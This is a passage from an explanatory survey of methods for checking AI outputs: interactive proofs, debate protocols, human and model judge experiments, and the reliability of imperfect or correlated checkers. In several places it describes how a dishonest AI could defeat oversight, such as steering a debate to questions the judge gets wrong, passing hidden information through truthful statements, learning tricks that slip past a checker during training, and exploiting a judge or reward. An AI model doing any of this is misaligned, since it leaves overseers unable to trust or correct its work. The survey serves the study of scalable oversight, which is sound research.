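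In this experiment the verifier only checked a certificate and asked no questions, so the result is weak evidence that a model could answer correctly throughout a 50-round exchange, where one arithmetic error makes an honest prover fail. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task. An AI that can run code can more easily use an ordinary program to compute its messages.

### Checking claims about a whole model

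In 2021, Goldwasser and three co-authors studied how a prover, such as a company, could convince a verifier that a trained model is nearly as accurate as the best model of its type. For some types of model, the verifier needs much less labelled data than training would take, but for at least one type it needs almost as much.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) builds on that work to check evaluation results. A proof of proximity catches claims that are far from the truth but may accept ones that are close.

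Suppose a company says its model gives harmful replies to 3% of requests, and an auditor wants to confirm this to within one percentage point. Working alone, the auditor would have to grade roughly 10,000 replies. In the simplest protocol, the auditor picks 10,000 requests, the company grades the replies and sends back every grade, and the auditor regrades a random sample. To shift the average by one point, the company has to falsify at least 100 grades. If the auditor regrades 300 replies, there is only about a 5% chance of missing every false grade.

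For a precision of *g*, the auditor has to grade only about 1/*g* replies instead of about 1/*g*². Couteau and colleagues prove that this number can't be reduced further, and they give a protocol in which the company sends much less data. The auditor still has to gather about 1/*g*² requests if they come from real use. About 1/*g* is enough if a shared program generates them, but a model may behave differently on artificial requests.

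People can also disagree about whether a reply is harmful. The protocols still work when the company's graders and the auditor's disagree about some replies, as long as *g* is more than twice the average disagreement. If they disagree about 2% of replies, the auditor can only check the claim to within a margin of more than four percentage points. Confirming a rate of 3% also doesn't show whether a particular reply is harmful.

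### Proving which model produced an answer

Someone who pays to use a large model over the internet can't see whether the company has substituted a cheaper one. A succinct argument could rule this out, but Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that producing one typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself. One system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

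Their alternative takes milliseconds. A neural network calculates its output in layers, and each number in a layer depends on the model's weights and on numbers in the layer before it. The company, which has already committed to the weights, commits to all these numbers with a tree of fingerprints. The user picks a number in the output at random and checks that it follows from the numbers that feed into it. The user then picks one of those at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

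Checking isolated numbers didn't work well because the differences between two models usually showed up only in the later layers. A path always passes through those layers and ends at an input the user knows.

This speed comes with weaker soundness. In tests on image classifiers and the language model Llama-2-7B, the check always caught a substitute that behaved very differently from the promised model. Several natural ways of forging the numbers also failed. But these results are experimental and don't establish a bound that holds for every cheating strategy. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for settings with many repeated queries, or where a company caught cheating has to pay a penalty.

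Even a flawless proof of inference shows only which computation the company ran. If the promised model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, the proof confirms only that the model recommended it. Such a proof is most useful alongside other evidence about the model. For example, a user who trusts an audit of the model can use proofs of inference to check that the audited model is the one answering.

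### Why the computation must be written down exactly

Chen and colleagues point out that the classical results on interactive proofs assume a computation with an exact mathematical description. In the last step of the sum-check example, the verifier had to calculate *g*(2, 3, 6), although the sum only involved 0s and 1s. Those numbers don't describe any guest list in the dinner example, so the verifier needed the formula to calculate the value.

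The verifier can't do this check if the sum counts the clauses in a contract that an experienced lawyer would reject. The lawyer can judge any clause in the contract, but there is no formula for the lawyer's judgement, so the verifier has nothing to put the 2, 3 and 6 into. The verifier can't ask the lawyer instead, because those numbers don't correspond to an actual clause.

The landlord with an AI-drafted lease could write a rule, such as a list of forbidden phrases, and have the AI prove that no clause breaks it. The proof would confirm that the lease follows the rule, but the landlord would still have to decide whether the rule covers every clause a lawyer would object to. Protocols that consult the lawyer directly need further assumptions, or a second AI that argues the opposite side.

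## When correctness depends on human judgement

A lawyer who checks an AI-drafted contract charges for every clause they judge. At five minutes a clause, a contract of 1,000 clauses takes about 83 hours. Skipping clauses is risky because small errors can be expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million.

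### Protocols that work with any oracle

A proof system relativises if it still works when the provers and the verifier can all consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Sum-check does not relativise, because its last step evaluates the computation at numbers that don't correspond to any real clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are also false for computations that can consult an oracle.

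Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, considers an interactive proof relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. People can answer questions, but nobody has the source code of their judgement, so a protocol has to work without it. This is a rule of thumb for tasks that depend on human judgement, and it doesn't apply to tasks like checking a factorisation.

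The requirement is very hard to meet with a single prover. Suppose a contract is good only if the lawyer judging it would approve all 1,000 clauses. One possible lawyer would approve every clause, and another would approve all but one, chosen at random. A verifier who asks about 100 clauses has only a 10% chance of asking about that clause. In the other 90% of cases, the two lawyers give identical answers, and a dishonest AI facing the second lawyer can say exactly what an honest AI would say facing the first.

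*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a general version of this. Its oracle gives a random answer to each new question and repeats that answer if asked again. For any time limit *t*, there are computations of *t* steps that can be checked only if the verifier asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to *t*, so checking saves almost nothing over running the computation. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover and the prover has limited computing power.

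A real lawyer is more predictable than a random oracle, so some contracts may still take little effort to check. But a protocol with one prover needs an extra assumption about the task or the oracle.

### When one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change.

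Suppose a company will sign a contract if its lawyer would approve at least 800 of the 1,000 clauses, and the AI predicts that the lawyer would approve 900. The AI must first list its predictions for all the clauses, so that it can't change them later. The verifier then picks 40 of the 900 clauses at random and shows them to the lawyer. If the lawyer would actually approve fewer than 800 clauses in total, she would reject at least 101 of the 900, and the chance that none of those appears in the sample is below 1%. At five minutes per clause, the check takes the lawyer a little over three hours, compared with 83 hours for the whole contract.

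If a single rejection were enough to fail this test, an honest AI that mispredicts the lawyer's judgement on 1% of clauses would fail about a third of the time. The verifier can avoid this by allowing a few rejections and drawing a larger sample.

Now suppose that a single bad clause among the 1,000 would ruin the deal, for instance by giving away the company's patents. A lawyer who reads 40 random clauses will miss it 96% of the time, and would have to read 990 to bring that down to 1%. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That guards against one lawyer's mistake, but it doesn't make a random sample any more likely to include the bad clause.

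The contract is a simple case because the AI can list all the questions in advance. Chen and colleagues also handle computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers. If a share ε of the answers can change without affecting the result, and the questions come in *d* stages, the verifier needs roughly *d*/ε answers from the oracle. With hash-based commitments like Kilian's, the verifier needs about 1/ε answers regardless of the number of stages, but the guarantee then covers only provers with limited computing power.

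The other protocol makes no assumption about robustness but needs an oracle with algebraic structure. Any database of yes-or-no entries can be extended to a low-degree polynomial that takes the right value at each real entry and some definite value everywhere else. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point and checks the two against the oracle there. If even one answer is wrong, the check fails at nearly every point, so the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question. The oracle must be able to answer questions about entries that don't exist, so a computer could fill this role but a human expert such as a lawyer couldn't.

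### Adding an opponent

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another solution, called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person with much less computing power decides which is right.

Suppose an AI called Alice has reviewed a company's archive of 1,048,576 clauses, one per step, and kept a running count of those that a lawyer would reject. Alice says the final count is 212. A second AI, Bob, says that this is wrong. The judge can settle the matter as follows:

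1. Alice states the count at the halfway point, say 97.
2. If Bob thinks 97 is wrong, the dispute moves to the first half. If he accepts it, the dispute moves to the second half.
3. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 20 halvings a single clause is left. Alice says, for example, that the count was 130 before clause 700,001 and still 130 after it.
4. The lawyer reads clause 700,001.

If Alice's total is false, at least one half must contain a false claim, and an honest Bob can always choose that half. If her total is true and she reports every midpoint honestly, both halves are true at every stage, so Bob can't lead the lawyer to a mistake. The method relativises because it uses no algebra. The last step can be anything the judge can decide, including a question of taste or law.

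Irving and his co-authors showed that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Unlike the single-prover theorem, this result holds relative to any oracle. The proof treats the problem as a game like chess, in which each debater plays one side and the judge looks only at the final position.

Debates in ordinary language can narrow a dispute in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls an outside library, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the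 rest of the code.

Debate also works on the contract where spot-checking failed. Bob names the clause that gives away the patents, and the lawyer reads only that clause. But if Bob misses the clause or colludes with Alice, the lawyer never sees it. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able systems, at least one of which is truthful, and that training may not produce such a pair.

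### What the debate theorems guarantee

In the 2018 theorem, even an honest debater may need an astronomical amount of computation. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives protocols that avoid this problem for computations a debater can carry out. The honest side wins with only slightly more work than the computation takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

The table gives their bounds, leaving out constant factors. *T* is the number of steps in the computation, *S* is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of a question to the human.

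| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | A fixed number |
| Cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | A fixed number |
| Cross-examination when human answers vary | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

In cross-examination, the debaters and the verifier can question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate with each other. With a language model, this only requires deleting the earlier messages. One debater, Alice, writes out the whole computation. The other, Bob, points to one supposed mistake, and the verifier checks only that part.

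The last row covers people who don't always give the same answer. *K* measures how sensitive the computation is to small changes in their answers. If the chance of a "yes" to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance that the whole computation ends in "yes" shifts by less than *K* points. For a very sensitive computation, *K* can be as large as *T*, and the protocol then saves no work. It saves work when *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*.

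Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the verifier puts the question to raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. An honest Alice is sure to win at least 60% of such debates and a dishonest one can win up to 40%, so the verifier has to repeat the debate and take the majority result. Even for *K* = 1, the published protocol requires millions of ratings of the disputed step. Nobody could run it as written, but the theorem does show that the number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the review.

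*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit with about a million gates, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for Alice's values at that gate and its two inputs, for a total of 23. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

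The judge can't do much better. If a judge reads *b* bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, there are at most 2^*b* positions in the input that the judge might read. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, *b* must therefore be at least log₂ *n*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough for every problem that debate can decide with a polynomial-time judge, and that randomness brings no real improvement. These results assume all-powerful debaters, and they count the bits the judge reads, not the time the judge spends. In a real dispute, one bit might be the answer to a legal question that takes an afternoon to settle.

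### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail when Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't find the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a product of two secret primes, is itself prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows it isn't. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number. If he guesses a range, Alice divides it again. With two ranges each time, Bob would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row to reach the error.

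In this example the judge could run the fast test and ignore the debate. Most arguments about contracts or research have no such test, so a long argument with one well-hidden flaw looks like a sound one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this problem arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

The 2023 protocols avoid it by making Alice write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every line works. The 2025 paper lets Alice keep her short, high-level argument but changes Bob's job. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

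1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she correctly said whether it was too high or too low. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by one point. Alice can't profit from the flaw because she doesn't know where it is either.

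The protocol makes it harder for an honest Alice to defend a good argument, because it lets Bob attack the argument by doubting every part of it slightly. Suppose a contract is valid only if all 1,000 of its clauses are valid. Bob claims that exactly one clause is invalid and that each is equally likely to be the one. His claim implies that the contract is certainly invalid, but on any particular clause Alice can show only that his probability estimate is off by 0.1 percentage points.

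The paper therefore requires the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The all-or-nothing contract has ρ = 1,000. Now suppose 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. About 150 of the 600, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

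If an honest Alice can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable, her average payoff over *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/256. If Alice is dishonest, Bob always has a strategy that limits her average payoff and takes only moderately more computation than she uses. His work grows roughly as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into very few subclaims per round.

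An unstable argument doesn't lead the judge to accept something false, but true arguments that depend on every detail fail along with the false ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says the protocol isn't very useful if stability fails for a large fraction of the questions people care about. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem until three of the co-authors found and fixed it. UK AISI's open problems include finding a more efficient estimator and a way to bring back counterarguments, which this protocol gives up.

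### Objecting to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob checks how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in its parts. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

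Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has more than a one in four chance of picking a paper she is wrong about. If Alice says instead that 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule one out. The rules let him object to such a narrow majority, and if he does, Alice loses even if she is right.

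When arguments have several levels, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 runs would reduce the chance of missing the lie to 1% or less. A person answers one question at the end of each run, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 questions if every claim rests on 99 others.

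These guarantees hold for each question, while those for the 2025 protocol hold only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which would make it harder to train.

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. Any method that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^*d* questions, even when Bob is honest. This count includes questions Bob answers himself by predicting what the human would say. In the 2023 protocols, the lawyer reads only one clause because Bob has already considered all 1,000. When one clause decides everything, someone has to read the whole contract, and debate helps only if an AI can do so more cheaply than a lawyer.

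The same measure, ρ, applies to the robust tasks that need only one prover. If a result still holds when a share ε of the answers changes, its ρ is at most about 1/ε.

### Choosing between two models with one question

Competing provers can also help a buyer choose between two AI models. Suppose a law firm wants the more accurate of two contract reviewers, to within one percentage point. Without the provers, it would need a lawyer to rule on roughly 10,000 clauses.

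*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) reduces this to one ruling. The firm draws the clauses at random and sends them to two competing provers. Each prover reports what the lawyer would say about every clause and what each model said. If the reports match, the firm uses them. If they differ, the firm checks one point of disagreement itself and takes all its figures from the prover that was right. This works if at least one prover is honest. The provers must also know the right answers already, so they have to do the work of finding them.

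Canetti and colleagues consider cases where getting even one answer is very expensive. To check a model's prediction of how two proteins interact, a laboratory may have to make and purify the proteins, then image them with an electron microscope.

A margin of one percentage point is too coarse for comparing two models that are both wrong on only a few inputs in a million. Canetti and colleagues give a protocol that picks a model whose error rate is at most, say, 1.1 times that of the better one, and the verifier still looks up the correct answer for only one input. With only one prover, the verifier would have to look up the correct answer for nearly every possible input. But unless the provers know something special about the models, the provers' work grows exponentially with the length of the input, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this.

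Relying on one expert's ruling is reasonable when the ruling is about a fact, such as a fact about a protein. But if two lawyers might disagree about a clause, a firm's choice of model could depend on which lawyer it asked.

### Judges who make mistakes

In most of these theorems, the human's answers are correct by definition. The caffeine protocol allows for people whose answers vary at random, but consistent errors are more dangerous. Debate reduces a long argument to one small question, so a dishonest debater who knows which questions the judge gets wrong can try to steer the argument towards one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about a limited set of questions. The debate-based safety case explicitly assumes that human input is reliable.

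The fallible checkers in Zhang and colleagues' model make a different kind of mistake, because they err in checking a matter of fact. Suppose each check has at least an even chance of exposing a false claim, and the person gets 1% of checks wrong. A false claim then passes each check at most 51% of the time, and a true claim passes at least 99% of the time. If a claim must pass five checks, the person accepts a false claim at most 3.5% of the time and rejects a true one at most 4.9% of the time. Five is the only number of checks that keeps both limits under 5%, since four could let through too many false claims and six could reject too many true ones.

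Checks also differ in how hard they are to do. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can meet such targets where one big check taking the same total effort would not, if each small check is sufficiently easier to do correctly. They don't measure how reliably people do either kind of check.

Even when every statement in a debate is accurate and the judge reaches the correct verdict, the debaters can still choose which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use this freedom to pass the judge other information without hurting its chances of winning.

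### Experiments with human and model judges

Most experiments have tested short, free-form debates, so they provide little evidence about the theorems, but they do show whether hearing both sides helps a judge. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters didn't have that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

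*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of debate with human judges. It used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, with ten pairs of true and false statements on each. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three turns of up to 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants, who each judged only one debate. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

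| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, by weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people, but they still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so a verifier could hardly rely on one such verdict. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

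Most model judges gained little or nothing. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was larger than the gain for GPT-5.2, but it could also be chance. Panels of model judges did no better, even with more members. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than a wrong one. Mixed panels showed the reverse. This matters because debate depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth.

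In an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, against 70.1% for the people themselves. So a model can be a more accurate judge than a person even if, as Carro and colleagues found, it gains less from the debate.

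Consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a stronger one, in which people consulted a strong model that was free to give its own view. In two studies, the oversight methods it tested did no better overall than this open consultation. This result is more useful to someone whose AI is honest and usually right than to someone who can't trust their AI, because open consultation depends on the AI having good intentions.

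Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. In one, debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than training on ordinary AI feedback did. In the other, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a given skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system, but success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

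## What an imperfect checker is worth

Many answers come with no certificate and no protocol that has a known soundness error. The verifier then has to rely on a set of tests, a busy colleague or a second AI model, any of which will sometimes accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. How far to trust an accepted answer depends on three numbers:

- *p*, the share of the AI's answers that are right
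- *t*, the true-accept rate, or the share of right answers that the checker accepts
- *f*, the false-accept rate, or the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts

Of all the AI's answers, a share *pt* are right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and an AI gives it 10,000 answers. The result depends heavily on how hard the task is for the AI:

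| | AI is right 30% of the time | AI is right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 2,850 of 3,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 140 of 7,000 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 95% | 32% |

On the harder task, most accepted answers are wrong, even though the checker is as good as before. Accepting every right answer would only raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 32% to 34%. To return that share to 95%, the checker would have to accept about one wrong answer in 2,000 instead of one in 50.

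It takes a lot of evidence to show that a checker rarely accepts wrong answers. If a checker rejects all 300 known wrong answers in a test, the verifier can be 95% confident that its false-accept rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 wrong answers. These should come from the AI being checked, working on similar tasks, because the false-accept rate is an average over the mistakes that AI tends to make. Unlike a soundness error, it does not limit the chance that the checker accepts the worst answer a hostile AI could send.

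### Searching until something passes

If an AI makes 100 wrong attempts and each has an independent 2% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A person who sees only the accepted attempt cannot tell that the AI discarded the others. Keeping that chance below 5% over 100 attempts would require a false-accept rate of about one in 2,000.

The number of attempts an AI makes before the checker accepts an answer is evidence about whether that answer is right. Suppose an AI solves half of its problems on 50% of attempts and can never solve the other half. With the same checker, an answer accepted on the first attempt is right 94% of the time, compared with 64% on the fifth attempt and 7% on the tenth. By the tenth attempt, the AI is probably working on a problem it can't solve, so any answer the checker accepts would be wrong.

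In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in short programming tasks. They let models retry until a program passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran the accepted programs on a larger hidden set. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For some models, even accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could make them as accurate. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and it could be zero for a weak model with a high penalty.

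The verifier should therefore limit the number of attempts and ask the AI how many it made. An untrusted AI might lie, so it is safer to keep at least one check that the AI can't run.

### Training against a checker

The 87% figure assumes that the AI learns nothing from one attempt to the next. If it repeats the same mistake, 100 attempts may be no more dangerous than one. But an AI that is rewarded in training for accepted answers learns which mistakes the checker misses.

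Suppose an AI can't solve a task at all, and one in 1,000 of its wrong answers contains a trick that always gets past the checker. The checker accepts 2% of the rest. The developer keeps the accepted answers, trains the AI to give answers in the same proportions as in that set, and repeats the process. The false-accept rate starts at 2% and rises to 7% after one round, 72% after two and 99% after three. By then nearly all of the AI's answers contain the trick, although the checker hasn't changed.

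Real training changes a model less neatly, but it can fail in the same way. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model on grade-school math with another model's score as its only reward. With many of the checkers they tried, the share of correct answers eventually fell below 20%.

### Whether models judge better than they produce

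Using a model as a checker makes most sense if models are better at judging answers than at producing them, a difference researchers call the generation–verification gap. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They define a checker's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the two cases in the table, the gains are 65 and 31 percentage points.

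Checking helped more on mathematical and logical problems than on other tasks. Models gained least from checking their own work, and strong models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a related model had written it. Newer models may also gain little because they already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

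The gap is less dependable for factual questions, because a model that never learned a fact may not recognise it either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. It also cites an earlier study that found no gap on a set of factual questions, and another in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them.

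The gap between recognising a correct answer and producing one is clearest for Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point in a network once. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that models learned to recognise these cycles without being able to produce them. But nobody needs a model as a checker for this task, because a short program can check a route without error.

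### Asking a model to revise its own answer

In self-revision, a model rereads its answer and may change it, with no new information. This can fix wrong answers but also spoil right ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and revision spoils 2% of its right answers, it has to fix 18% of the wrong ones to break even. At the same spoil rate, a model that is right half the time has to fix only 2%. More accurate models therefore need a more reliable way to revise.

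According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found that prompting a model to revise its answer is unreliable without outside feedback. Later results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found significant gains both with and without outside help, though the gains were steadier when models could consult outside sources. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models such as GPT-3.5 fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper attributes this to the stronger model's remaining errors being deeper and harder to repair. The models it names are all old, so the exact ratio may not hold for current ones.

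Training can teach a model to judge its own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) rewards a model when its verdict on its own answer matches a known solution. The model still needs outside feedback, but gets it during training.

A user can test whether revision helps by running it on problems with known answers and counting how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. A more confident tone in the revised answer is not evidence that the answer improved.

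### Combining several weak checkers

Requiring two checkers to both accept an answer is very effective if their errors are independent. On the task where the AI is right 1% of the time, suppose each checker accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Adding the second checker would then raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 32% to 96%. If the second checker instead accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepted, the share rises only to 48%.

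In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 checkers of very uneven quality. Some were language models acting as judges, and others were reward models, which are trained to score answers. The method estimates each checker's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others, using known answers for about 1% of the questions, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Together, the checkers picked one of 100 answers that a Llama model gave to each question. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right, on average over four sets of questions and on the hardest set, GPQA Diamond, which covers advanced science.

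| How the answer was chosen | Average | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Ten leading reward models, equally weighted | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| 33 checkers, weighted by estimated accuracy | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% | 81.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, the equally weighted reward models did slightly worse than taking the first answer, so it matters how the verifier combines the checkers. Adding more checkers helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions. The method also struggled on a set of competition problems where right answers were rare, as we would expect, because false accepts make up a larger share of accepted answers when fewer answers are right.

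### When checkers make the same mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their ten open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above five. The formula describes how much the panel's average error varies, so it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

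More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of one set of comparisons. But all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer.

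The same problem arises between a checker and the AI it checks. Lu and colleagues found that a checker helps less the more its own answers resemble the solver's, and that checkers from a different model family helped most. Choosing a checker from a different family may be less useful for the strongest models, because in Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three of Google's Gemini models.

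Leading models shared far fewer errors with the smaller open-weight judges than with one another. Adding five of these judges to six leading models roughly doubled the panel's independent information on the same comparisons. But a less accurate judge can add independent information and still make the final vote less accurate. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a second data set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% against 68.0%.

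A checker that works differently, such as by running a calculation or looking up a source, seems more likely to make different mistakes, but this needs testing too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Training models to give checkable answers

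Prover–verifier training is meant to improve the checker and the answers together. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a game between two neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for correctly answering a yes-or-no question, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. The prover is therefore rewarded for helping the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and for misleading it when the correct answer is "no".

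The game works as intended when the verifier commits to a method of checking before it sees the question, and the prover then responds to that method. If the prover has to fix its strategy first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would learn to use anything informative against it. If the verifier already knows the question when it chooses its strategy, it can choose the right answer without learning to check anything.

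In one experiment, a verifier had to tell whether a small plus sign in an image was blue, but could look at only part of the image. A prover learned to send the location of a blue plus, and the verifier learned to look there. Anil and colleagues then stopped training the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still correct. A verifier that had trained only with a cooperative prover was wrong every time it answered "yes".

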